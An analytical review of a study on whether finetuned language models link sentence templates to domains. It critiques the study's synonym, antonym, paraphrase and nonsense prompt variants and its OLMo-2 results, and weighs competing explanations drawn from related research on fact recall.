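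The cancellation isn't exact. According to the taxonomy, a double negative does not always mean the same as the plain positive. For example, "not unhappy" is weaker than "happy". "Superficial" is also ambiguous, because a place that lacks a superficial detachment could in principle have a deep one. Still, "France" is a sensible answer. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of models' sensitivity to rewording, counts a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt loses no information needed to find it. By that standard, the country ANTONYM is arguably closer to a clumsy synonym. Similar scores on SYNONYM and ANTONYM would then not be evidence that a model had ignored the meaning.

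That defence of the model works only if the model can handle two reversals, and an early model could not. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, trained a small BERT model from scratch on sentences built from ten pairs of opposites, so that anything that "is good" also "is not bad". The model reproduced the training sentences with an accuracy of 0.9 but reached only 0.2 on new ones. Today's models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how they would interpret "lack a superficial detachment".

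The wording "Paris is generally understood to lack a fundamental association with …" would avoid the question, because it has the same tags and reverses the meaning only once. Another of the published antonyms, "Common ignorance suggests that [subject] rarely connects to [object]", is ambiguous. "Rarely" reverses the claim, but a reader may take a claim that comes from ignorance to be false, which reverses it again.

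### Negated questions and the answers they allow

Clean reversals pose their own difficulty because models often fail to act on negation even when no special template is involved. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 test examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks. The eight models repeated their original answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 54% for OLMo 3-7B-Instruct.

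Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process negation. Negation weakens retrieval of the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same type, such as another capital city. When the original fact has strong enough support, the model still gives the original answer despite this weakening.

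A model is therefore especially likely to give the original answer to an ANTONYM prompt when the pair is famous, such as Paris and France, whatever the template. Kassner and Schütze found the same tendency in much older models, using facts from T-REx, which is also the source of Shaib and colleagues' entity pairs. For relations in which many subjects share one object, BERT-large gave the same top answer to the original and the negated sentence 45% of the time, and one version of ELMo did so 89% of the time. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly relied on how often the subject and the answer occur together.

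A high in-domain ANTONYM score means little unless it is compared with the score in another domain's template. A model that merely ignores negation should score about as high in both, so the comparison helps distinguish this failure from a syntactic shortcut tied to the domain.

Negated questions are also hard to score because they can have many correct answers. For example, Spain, Peru and Japan are all places where Paris is not located. Yoon and colleagues therefore check whether the answer changes and, if it does, whether it stays in the same category, which it did in 87% to 98% of cases.

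This kind of scoring would also suit DISFLUENT. If a model completes "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under …" with "Spain", a score based on the correct entity counts the answer as an error, just as it would count "blue". But the model has named a country when the sentence gave it no reason to. That is arguably better evidence of a link between template and domain than "France", which the word "Paris" could prompt on its own. Accuracy combines recognition of the domain with recall of the fact, and checking the answer's category would separate them.

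The problem is easier to see with a fixed set of labels. In their tests of finished models, Shaib and colleagues asked models to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One ANTONYM prompt asks "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" If the tweet is positive, "negative" and "neutral" are both correct. But the expected answer in the published examples is still the original label, "positive", so a model scores only if it ignores "not".

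In one of those examples, about a risotto recipe, GPT-4o-mini answered "neutral", which is acceptable but does not match the expected label. In another, the prompt asked how the attitude of a tweet about a film would *not* be labelled, and the model replied that it would likely be labelled positive. It had answered the question without the negation, and its answer matched the expected label.

A model that always interpreted "not" correctly would score zero on such prompts, while one that ignored the prompt and picked a label at random would score about a third. Inserting "not" also adds an adverb, which changes the tag sequence that ANTONYM is supposed to keep.

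### Nonsense that keeps too much or too little

The best-known DISFLUENT example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", matches "Where is Paris located?" only in its coarse tags. Replacing "where" also removes the question word, a grammatical sign that the prompt is a question. "Why sits Paris clouded?" would match all four fine tags but would still not be a question about location.

The country version does match tag for tag, but its structure still changes. In "Paris is generally understood", "is" helps form a passive, whereas in "Paris operates bleakly frozen", "operates" is the main verb. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives a natural example of the same problem. The phrase "ate the mango with a spoon" matches "liked the twist in the plot" tag for tag, but "with a spoon" modifies "ate", while "in the plot" modifies "twist". The paper's manual checks suggested that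 a tag sequence usually corresponds to one structure in practice, but they covered ordinary sentences, and random words may behave differently.

Other researchers who made nonsense text took more care over which words to replace. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) used invented words like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", matched to the fine-grained part-of-speech tags of the originals. Invented words have no meaning, so they avoid the associations of real words such as "purple" and "happiness". *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses real words but shuffles only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, each among words with the same fine-grained tag, and leaves determiners and prepositions in place.

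The country DISFLUENT prompt also changes those small words, and the change to the last one matters most. "France" follows "association with" quite naturally, but "happiness under France" is odd, so a model might avoid that answer even if it had learned to expect a country from the template. "Paris is bleakly frozen to squeeze a purple happiness with …" would be just as meaningless and have the same tags, but it would keep the original small words. A low score on that version would be stronger evidence that the model does not rely on the template.

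A high DISFLUENT score can have other explanations. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) finds that models can often understand garbled text by filtering out noise and inferring meaning from the remaining words. In the country prompt, the only useful word left is "Paris", so a correct answer could come from a memorised pair. A classification prompt may contain many more clues. If a nonsensical instruction still comes with a tweet and a list of three moods, a model can work out the task from those.

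*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) found that models learning from a few examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with helpful ones. Some misleading instructions also made no practical difference, although instructions for an unrelated task reduced performance. A model may therefore succeed with a senseless instruction by inferring the task from other evidence, without any learned link to a template.

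### Synonyms and paraphrases that change more than one thing

Wordings meant to preserve meaning also need checking. "Whereabouts is Paris situated?", the published synonym for "Where is Paris located?", invites a more specific reply, such as "in the north of France, on the Seine". *perturber* (2026), a tool that automatically rewords test prompts, provides a rough measure of this risk. A separate language model judged that formatting changes always preserved the meaning, but that word-level changes did so only 74% of the time.

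PARAPHRASE has a larger problem because it changes several things at once. The country version has 13 words besides the entities, compared with nine in EXACT. It moves Paris from the beginning of the sentence almost to the end, and it replaces "association with …" with "between Paris and …". A model could easily continue "between Paris and" with "London". That final phrase might lower the score even if the model had never learned a link between the original template and countries.

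*SPENCE* (2026) tested models that turn ordinary questions into database queries, and found that accuracy fell as the syntax of paraphrases became less like the original. Accuracy still fell among paraphrases with similar amounts of word overlap, so differences in vocabulary alone are unlikely to explain the decline. The paper also checked whether paraphrase length could explain it. Similar checks on PARAPHRASE would help show how much of a drop comes from grammar.

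A simpler remedy is to change the sentence structure but keep the words. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests 23 models on two sets of prompts, one that replaces words with synonyms and another that rearranges sentences, for instance from active to passive. A rearranged version of the country template could be "It is generally understood that Paris has a fundamental association with …" This keeps nearly all the trained words and the same ending, so a fall in accuracy from EXACT would be much easier to attribute to the change in grammar.

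## The experiment on synthetic relational data

Shaib and colleagues first applied the five wordings to models whose final training they controlled. In an ordinary training set, a template may go with a domain in some prompts but not in others, which makes it hard to tell how much of that link a model has learned. They therefore wrote a small, specific dataset in which the link had no exceptions, and finetuned existing models on it, meaning they trained the models further on that text.

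### Real facts in artificial sentences

The facts come from T-REx, a dataset that pairs entries in Wikidata, a public database, with Wikipedia text that expresses them. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, country and France. Software matched the entries to the text, and T-REx's creators put the accuracy of the matching at 97.8%.

Shaib and colleagues took their copy of T-REx from LAMA, a test of how many facts a language model has already learned. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built the T-REx part of LAMA from 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each.

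In the newer study, Shaib and colleagues name 24 relations, six in each of four groups, but report training on 17. These are probably the relations that are also in LAMA. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), a study of how prompts draw facts out of models, lists all 41 LAMA relations, and exactly 17 of the 24 are among them.

| Group | Relations in LAMA | Relations not in LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | country, place of birth, place of death, country of citizenship, continent, capital | none |
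| Persons | occupation, position held, native language, religion | award received, educated at |
| Organisations | instance of, headquarters location, owned by, named after, has part | founded by |
| Creative works | genre, country of origin | author, director, composer, based on |

If this is right, the creative works group has only two relations, while the locations group has six. The groups are also loose, because "instance of" gives the subject's type and so applies to rivers and provinces as well as to organisations.

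The training set has 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* lists only 14,804 facts in total for the 17 relations. Unless Shaib and colleagues used a larger version of the data, some facts must appear more than once in the training set, perhaps in different words.

Some relations also have one very common answer. For *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, researchers optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random parameters, which could not know any facts. It still scored 72.3% on continents, 60.1% on native languages, 55.3% on genres and 53.7% on religions, almost entirely by giving the most common answer, such as "jazz" for a genre. A model could therefore do fairly well on these four relations by linking a template to a single answer and ignoring the subject. This would not produce a high average over all 17 relations, because the same model scored only 9% on headquarters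 locations and 1.9% on countries. But Shaib and colleagues report averages over all the relations, which could hide differences between these four and the rest.

### One template for each relation

Each relation has a single template. The template for "country" is the nine-tag sequence in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". Sentences for "instance of" are structured differently, as in "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding …". Shaib and colleagues wrote two sentences by hand, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to generate the others, and checked and corrected its output. They also compared the pairs of neighbouring tags in the templates and found little overlap.

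All the training sentences express a vague association, so they do not specify which fact the model should supply. For example, both the capital and the continent of the United Kingdom have a "fundamental association" with it. Petroni and colleagues had used ordinary wordings such as "[S] was born in [O]", in which the verb specifies the kind of fact.

Under the earlier definition, P(t|d) is 1 because every example of a relation has that relation's template. If the 17 relations were equally common, P(t) would be 1/17, so the template would be 17 times as common within its domain as overall. P(d|t) is also 1, because no other relation uses the template. Few real datasets could link template and domain this strongly. The dataset also has no exceptions like the 100 in the geography example, which encouraged the model to attend to the words.

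### Finetuning and the test items

Shaib and colleagues finetuned models from OLMo-2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For each size they used a Base version, which had only been pretrained, and an Instruct version, which had also been post-trained. Comparing the two could show whether post-training protects a model from the shortcut.

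Each model went through the training set three times in batches of four examples, with a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, of 3 × 10⁻⁵. If every batch produced one adjustment, there were about 16,200 in total. In testing, the models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The results are therefore the share of correct answers, whereas the reliance score that Shaib and colleagues define uses the probability of the correct answer.

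They do not describe a separate set of facts for testing, and the scores suggest that the test reused facts from training. The 1B Instruct model scored 0.93 on EXACT prompts, even though the relations include obscure facts such as where people were born and died. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, the larger BERT model scored only 54.9% on LAMA after finetuning on other T-REx facts. BERT is older and smaller, so the comparison is rough. But the 13B Instruct model scored only 0.94, and one would expect a model 13 times the size to do noticeably better on facts it had not just been trained on. If the test did reuse the training facts, the EXACT score measures how well a model memorised its training sentences, and the other scores measure how well it recalls the same facts when the wording changes.

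A cross-domain item combines a fact from one relation with a sentence from another. For example, "Paris" goes into the "genre" sentence, and the expected answer is still "France". Shaib and colleagues also make cross-domain items from the other wordings, so a cross-domain SYNONYM item puts "Paris" into the synonym version of the "genre" sentence.

"Cross-domain" here can mean a fairly small change of subject. In one published item, the United Kingdom appears in the "country" sentence and the expected answer is "London", but the 7B Instruct model answered "England". The fact presumably comes from the relation "capital", which is in the same location group as "country". Another item puts Massachusetts and Boston into a "continent" sentence. The domain in this experiment is therefore the relation, and the four groups matter much less than their names suggest.

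### Accuracy in each template

The table gives the results for the Instruct models. Each cell shows in-domain accuracy before the arrow and cross-domain accuracy after it.

| Model | EXACT | SYNONYM | ANTONYM | PARAPHRASE | DISFLUENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.22 → 0.27 |
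| 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.50 | 0.13 → 0.24 |

Every model's in-domain accuracy on EXACT, SYNONYM and ANTONYM prompts is between 0.90 and 0.94. Accuracy falls by 0.37 to 0.54 when the same facts appear in another relation's template. The models still answer 40% to 56% of these cross-domain items correctly, so they have not lost the facts altogether.

The Base models perform similarly. Their in-domain accuracy on these three wordings is between 0.91 and 0.94, and it falls by 0.45 to 0.57 across domains. At each size, the Instruct version scores 0.03 to 0.07 higher than the Base version on cross-domain EXACT prompts. In both versions, accuracy on EXACT prompts falls least for the 7B model and most for the 13B model. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction tuning mitigates the problem, which seems right for models in this range.

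They also write that accuracy drops by about 0.40 to 0.60 for every wording except DISFLUENT, but the drops for PARAPHRASE range from 0.05 to 0.34.

The abstract of *Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that the correlation can lower performance by a mean of 0.51 ± 0.06, but doesn't specify which scores this covers. The figure almost certainly comes from the EXACT prompts, where performance fell by 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 for the Instruct models and by 0.56, 0.45 and 0.57 for the Base models. These falls have a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The falls on SYNONYM prompts have the same mean, but their standard deviation is only 0.03.

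The 0.51 is thus a drop of about 51 percentage points, from an average of 93% to 42%. The ± 0.06 shows how much the six models differ, not how much results vary between repeated training runs. Shaib and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences between models, such as the advantage of the Instruct versions, could be due to chance.

### Synonyms and antonyms

The models' in-domain scores on SYNONYM and ANTONYM prompts never differ by more than 0.01. Shaib and colleagues take this as evidence that syntax can override meaning, since the two wordings are supposed to mean opposite things. This inference depends on the antonyms reversing the meaning, and the published one for "country" arguably keeps the original meaning.

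They also note that the 13B Instruct model's accuracy falls by 0.37 on ANTONYM prompts and by 0.51 on SYNONYM prompts, and suggest that it may rely more on syntax when the meaning is less clear. This seems inconsistent with their method, in which a large cross-domain fall is a sign of reliance on syntax. By that standard, the smaller fall on ANTONYM prompts suggests less reliance on syntax.

The ANTONYM fall is the smaller of the two in all six models, but in four of them the difference is 0.04 or less. The gap is wider only in the 7B and 13B Instruct models, at 0.07 and 0.14. With only one run of each model, there is little difference here to explain.

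### Paraphrases and model size

Larger models were much more accurate on paraphrases. In-domain accuracy on PARAPHRASE rose from 0.53 to 0.75 to 0.84 across the three Instruct models, and from 0.47 to 0.60 to 0.81 across the Base models. Shaib and colleagues attribute the gains to both scale and post-training. Scale seems to matter more, because going from 1B to 13B added 0.31 for the Instruct models and 0.34 for the Base models, while going from Base to Instruct at the same size added between 0.03 and 0.15.

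A model that relied only on the template would fail on the paraphrases. The 1B models come closest to this, but even they answer about half the paraphrases correctly. The 13B Instruct model loses only 0.10 between EXACT and PARAPHRASE, so most of what it learned doesn't depend on the exact sequence of tags.

Small changes of wording can also have large effects when a model hasn't been trained to link a template to an answer. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* reports an example from the relation "position held", which is also among the 17. When the prompt ended "has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Adding the word "a" raised this to 50.9%.

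Accuracy also improves less with size across domains. For the Instruct models, cross-domain PARAPHRASE accuracy rises from 0.44 to 0.63 and then falls to 0.50 as model size increases. The gap between in-domain and cross-domain paraphrases is 0.34 for the 13B version, compared with 0.09 for the 1B version. Neither kind of paraphrase is supposed to have a trained template, so the template is unlikely to cause that gap. Words kept from the trained sentence, such as "fundamental association", are a more plausible cause.

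### Nonsense sentences

The question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" made the study widely known. Shaib and colleagues use it in their introduction but don't name the model that answered "France". In the MIT News article, Zewe describes the example as something that might happen, but adds that models "often still responded with the correct answer" to complete nonsense. Dataconomy's *Study LLMs favor sentence structure over meaning* (2025) goes further and presents the example as actual behaviour of the finetuned OLMo models.

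The finetuning results don't support this. DISFLUENT accuracy is at most 0.28 across the six models and both kinds of template. The in-domain average is 0.18, so the models gave the expected answer, such as "France", to fewer than one in five nonsense sentences. The 13B models gave it least often, at 0.13 for Instruct and 0.07 for Base.

Even the correct replies give no evidence that the models linked templates to relations. If the tags of the "country" template were enough to make a model supply a country, nonsense in that template should elicit "France" more often than nonsense in the "genre" template. The average was slightly lower in-domain (0.18) than cross-domain (0.22), and no model did better in-domain. The correct replies may occur because some subjects lead a model to produce the associated object in almost any sentence.

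Shaib and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the low accuracy shows that models separate meaning from syntax when a sentence is no longer fluent, and that the small cross-domain gain could mean the models had overfitted to well-formed sentences. Public accounts of the work omit both remarks.

The published sample of errors from the 7B Instruct model gives a little evidence on whether wrong answers at least fit the template's relation. It includes four nonsense sentences in which the model missed the cross-domain answer:

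| Subject and expected object | Relation the template came from | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Langarud County, Iran | occupation | "a white light", then a fragment |
| Nintendo, Japan | occupation | "Nintendo" |
| Massachusetts, Boston | continent | "days of its passage" |
| Ontario, Toronto | headquarters location | "the Ottawa River" |

None of the answers is an occupation or a continent. The Ottawa River, which runs along the border of Ontario, is a place but not a possible location for a headquarters. The sentence about Langarud County begins "Luminous staplers hover beneath", and "a white light" looks like an attempt to continue that image. In these cases, the model seems to have followed the words, however strange, and ignored the relation that had gone with the tags, but four errors are far too few to establish this.

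"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" also differs in form from the training sentences, because it is a question and they are statements with a missing ending. It illustrates the hypothesis that Shaib and colleagues set out to examine, and isn't an item from this test. Their DISFLUENT scores are the best available evidence of how often finetuned models behave as the hypothesis predicts.

The models therefore match only part of the syntax-domain profile. Their high in-domain scores on EXACT, SYNONYM and ANTONYM fit it, as does the drop in another template. But they lack the high in-domain DISFLUENT scores and the uniformly low cross-domain scores that the profile also requires. Their learning seems to carry over to new words when the sentence keeps its structure and still describes some sort of connection. It mostly fails to carry over when the structure stays the same but the words are unrelated,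 such as those about staplers and purple happiness. A pure rule of the form "this tag sequence means a country" would apply in both cases.

### A complete correlation, planted by finetuning

The experiment shows what can happen when a template and a relation always occur together. Shaib and colleagues built that link into the synthetic data, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces one.

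They also tested only this one strength. A fuller experiment would give each relation its own template in, say, 60%, 80% and 95% of the examples and use other templates for the rest. If accuracy fell sharply only near 100%, real datasets with a few exceptions might be fairly safe. A steady decline would be more worrying. Fully mixing the templates would also provide a control, showing how well the same models complete the same facts when no template is tied to a relation.

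*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of a spurious correlation that did not involve grammar. After finetuning models of several sizes, the researchers asked the models questions about 5,000 people they had learned about, and averaged the accuracy over six attributes. They also asked about people who were new to the models, where the right reply was "I don't know". Stronger correlations substantially lowered accuracy on the known people and made the models less likely to reply "I don't know" about the unknown ones. The result makes it plausible that the strength of a template's link matters too, but it doesn't show how strong the link must be to cause harm.

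Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The OLMo-2 models had to complete each sentence without such steps. A reasoning model could in principle detect that "a fundamental association" might refer to several facts, or that a sentence about evaporating staplers has no correct completion. Zewe reports that the researchers want to study reasoning models next.

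## Why accuracy falls when a fact is put in another domain's template

The finetuned OLMo-2 models correctly completed more than 90% of facts when each was in its own template, but on average only about 40% when the template came from another relation. Shaib and colleagues attribute the difference to a learned link between grammar and domain. Two other explanations fit the same scores. One does not involve domains, and the other is that the models follow a convention of their training data that the test counts as an error.

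### Three explanations and their premises

Shaib and colleagues favour an explanation that might be called template pull. On this account, finetuning teaches the model to expect a certain kind of answer after a certain sentence pattern, such as a genre after the "genre" pattern. When "Paris" appears in that pattern, the expectation makes genres more probable and "France" less so, and this effect is strong enough to outweigh the link between Paris and France, which the model still has. If this is true, wrong answers should fit the relation that the template came from, and a borrowed template should lower accuracy more than a pattern the model has never seen.

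The narrow recall explanation assumes that the model learned each fact by predicting the end of one kind of sentence and can recall it only in similar contexts. It also assumes that a sentence for another relation is not similar enough. This explanation does not depend on domains, so any unfamiliar context would lower accuracy, and there would be no particular reason for wrong answers to suit the template.

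The remaining explanation is that the training sentences lack a relation. They are worded vaguely and don't specify which fact about the subject the model should supply. The training set averages about two examples per subject, though some may be repeats. To learn two facts about one subject, such as the capital and the continent of the United Kingdom, a model can only tell them apart by which sentence is used. If it later treats the "genre" sentence as a request for a genre, it is applying the rule it had to learn in training, but the result is an error according to the answer key.

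Template pull and a missing relation describe much the same behaviour, but they differ over whether it is a fault. "How is Paris governed?" has a definite meaning, so a model that answers "France" has followed the pattern instead of the meaning. The neutral "genre" sentence doesn't specify what kind of answer is wanted, so a model that follows the pattern there isn't overriding any meaning. It is also hard to call the model's rule a shortcut when it could not have learned a better one from the data.

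| Prediction | Template pull | Narrow recall | Missing relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers suit the borrowed template | Yes | No particular reason to | Yes |
| A new pattern does as much harm as a borrowed one | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Accuracy still falls if the sentence names the relation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy still falls if templates have no link to relations | No | Yes | No |

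More than one of these could be at work in the same model, perhaps on different facts.

### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

The idea behind narrow recall comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). The researchers invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, finetuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

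When each person had a single biography, the models learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A larger model still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity at several points in a biography. When a model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. These models seem to have predicted the employer from all the earlier details together, so a question that gave only the person's name was not enough. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were a partial exception,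 and the models answered 33% of questions about them correctly. When a model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could identify the employer before any other detail had appeared.

The parallel with OLMo-2 is loose. Each neutral sentence contains only a subject and a stock phrase, with no earlier details. The equivalent failure would be a model that predicts "France" from "Paris" and the "country" phrase together but not from "Paris" alone. OLMo-2 was also pretrained on trillions of tokens, which must have included Paris and France together in many wordings, whereas the biography models were trained only on biographies. Narrow recall would therefore presumably affect obscure facts much more than famous ones.

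### Facts inserted into Markov chains

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies the problem using abstract tokens instead of natural language. Each fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, like Paris and France. There are 100 such pairs. The rest of each 50-token sequence is made up of three filler tokens, generated by a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. If the filler tokens are A, B and C, one chain might usually follow A with B, while another usually follows A with C.

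A template here consists of a chain and two reserved positions, one in the first half of the sequence for the source and one in the second half for the target. Like a syntactic template, it is a recurring frame that can hold different facts, though it has no parts of speech. Behnia and colleagues used ten templates and varied the share in which each fact appeared during training, from 10% (one template) to 90% (nine). They call this share the diversity level.

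They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch for 30,000 steps. The main models had four layers. To test recall, they gave a model the first half of a sequence, including the source, and had it generate the second half. Recall counted as successful if the second half contained the correct target and no other fact token. Some test sequences put a fact in a template it had appeared in during training, and others put it in a template that the model had seen only with other facts.

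That second kind of sequence closely resembles a cross-domain item, since the model has learned both the fact and the template but was never trained on them together. At the lowest diversity level, each fact also has exactly one template, as in the synthetic data of Shaib and colleagues. But these sequences have no relations, and each source has only one target, so a failure can't come from uncertainty about which fact to supply.

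Every model eventually recalled its facts perfectly in their own templates. Recall in new templates depended on diversity, and on how the templates differed from one another:

| What differs between templates | Recall in new templates at low diversity |
|---|---|
| Only the filler statistics | High, after a slight delay |
| Only the reserved positions | Severe failure |
| Both | Failure |

When the target is always in the same position, the model can use that position to determine when to produce it, and one template is nearly enough. English sentence patterns differ in length and in where they put the subject, so the synthetic sentences are probably closer to the templates that differ in both ways. Neither more training nor more layers fixed recall in the two failing cases, although 10-layer models learned faster than 1-layer ones. This is consistent with the OLMo-2 results, where the fall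 in accuracy was about as large at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion.

### The cost of diversity and the layers involved

Models trained with more diversity learned more slowly, even in familiar templates. After about 3,000 steps, models trained with intermediate diversity had the best recall in new templates, but those trained with the most diversity had caught up by 16,000 steps. Early on, the models trained with the most diversity also did poorly in familiar templates, so they lacked training time, not the ability to transfer facts. The delay was slight when only the positions varied.

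Behnia and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. The embedding layer, at the input, converts each token into a list of numbers. The unembedding layer, at the output, converts the network's final list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The researchers took trained parts from a model at 90% diversity, froze them inside a new model and trained the rest at 10% diversity. These are the results in new templates after 10,000 steps, for templates that differed in both ways:

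| Parts taken from the diverse model | Recall | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 54.5% |
| Unembedding | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Embedding | 5.4% | 99.4% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 88.8% | 99.5% |

The position score gives half its weight to having a fact token in the reserved position and half to having filler everywhere else. A model that always put one fact token in the wrong position would score about 48%, so the unaided model usually missed the reserved position. With the diverse model's embedding layer, it nearly always put a fact token there, but nearly always the wrong one. The unembedding layer alone raised recall to 60%, and both layers together raised it to nearly 89%.

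The unembedding layer and the rest of the network therefore both contribute to the failure. When the researchers retrained only the unembedding layer of a low-diversity model on diverse data, recall barely improved, because the rest of the network had not learned suitable features. The unembedding layer also seems to cause the slow learning at high diversity. When models were given an unembedding layer already trained in the diverse model, they learned to recall facts at a similar pace whatever the diversity of their training data.

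The network can implement the general rule at every diversity level, and that rule fits even the low-diversity data perfectly. But training on low-diversity data reaches a different solution that fits equally well, much as the network that sorted stars from moons learned position instead of shape.

Pretraining may not have protected OLMo-2's recall of the famous facts. Behnia and colleagues took a model that already had good recall in new templates and continued its training at 10% diversity, which made that recall worse. Finetuning OLMo-2 with one sentence per relation could have had the same effect on facts it already knew in many wordings.

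But the experiment does not completely rule out template pull. If each of 100 facts has one template out of ten, each template goes with only about ten facts, and a model could learn to favour those ten targets when that template appears. The model with only the borrowed embedding layer, which put wrong facts in the right place, may have been doing this. The recall measure records only whether the target was correct, not which wrong target the model produced, so it cannot show whether this happened.

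### Narrow recall in pretrained models

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the clearest example in a model that had already been pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers finetuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented capitals in the form "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards, the model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly. Four times as much training made no difference.

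Both prompts name the relation, so a missing relation cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Template pull cannot explain it either, because the training data tied neither pattern to a different relation. Narrow recall alone therefore reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to zero.

The facts were still in the model. On the failing prompt, Jang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with the state from the statement prompt, and accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, which suggests that the state carried a general way of retrieving capitals rather than the answer itself.

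One experiment separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it by training models in two stages. In the first, one model saw 1,000 capitals only in statements, while another saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second, both models had identical training on statements of 1,000 new capitals. The five-form model then completed the list prompt for 97.7% of the new capitals it was tested on, although it had seen them only in statements and had never seen the list prompt.

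One of their controls is closer to the OLMo-2 case. Its first stage trained a model only on lines such as "Capital of X: Y", with the wrong capital for every country. The second stage trained it on new capitals written as statements. The model then completed the list prompt correctly for 63.9% of the new capitals, so practice with a similar form on other facts was enough for it to retrieve many new ones. The OLMo-2 models had comparable practice, because the "genre" sentence appeared throughout their finetuning with other subjects. On this evidence, narrow recall should have lowered their accuracy less than it lowered Pythia's. But the Markov-chain models had the same kind of practice and still failed, so the two studies suggest different outcomes, and the size of the effect in OLMo-2 is hard to predict.

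Pythia's accuracy depended most on the last few words before the answer. Changing the colon in the list prompt to "is" raised accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Across 16 prompts, average accuracy rose from 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four did. Replacing "capital" with "main city" in the statement reduced accuracy to 18.7%.

The OLMo-2 results only partly fit this explanation. The "country" sentence ends in "fundamental association with" and the "genre" sentence in "established relationship with". They share only the last word, so poor recall would be unsurprising. But the SYNONYM version of the "country" sentence ends in "significant connection to", which shares no words with the original ending, and the models still scored at least 0.91 on in-domain SYNONYM prompts. If narrow recall explains the cross-domain fall, the models must have tied their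 facts to something broader than the exact final words, such as the sentence structure or the general sense of the phrase.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model with 27 billion parameters. After training on facts in a plain question-and-answer layout, the model answered 78% of reworded questions in the same layout, but only 30% when the questions came in the format of a chat with an assistant.

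A change of wording can also lower accuracy, particularly when a model has many facts to store. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) taught a 32-billion-parameter model invented facts that linked names to digits, with two training templates per fact and no link between templates and domains. They tested it on direct questions, on paraphrases, and on questions that described the relation in new words.

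| Facts taught | Error on direct questions | Error on paraphrases | Error with the relation reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% |

Rewording therefore lowered accuracy by between 12 and 29 points at these two loads. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with limited memory stores some facts imprecisely, and that recall of these facts fails first when the question changes. OLMo-2's accuracy fell by between 37 and 57 points across domains on the wordings other than PARAPHRASE and DISFLUENT. The models and training methods differ too much for a close comparison, but narrow recall could plausibly explain a good part, though not all, of a fall that size.

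There is also evidence that repetitive training need not damage simple recall. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, either by repeating one statement in two formats or through 24 varied examples. Even after long repetition, the models answered direct and paraphrased questions accurately, but they had difficulty using the facts. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model trained by repetition could often state such a fact but fail to conclude, for instance, that a Zorvathine vessel holding liquid nitrogen would melt.

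The difference from Pythia may come from what a model can already do. Jang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 60.3% on the list prompt under the same procedure that left Pythia-410M at zero. OLMo-2 Instruct has been trained extensively to answer questions, so narrow recall might also affect it less than a small model without that training.

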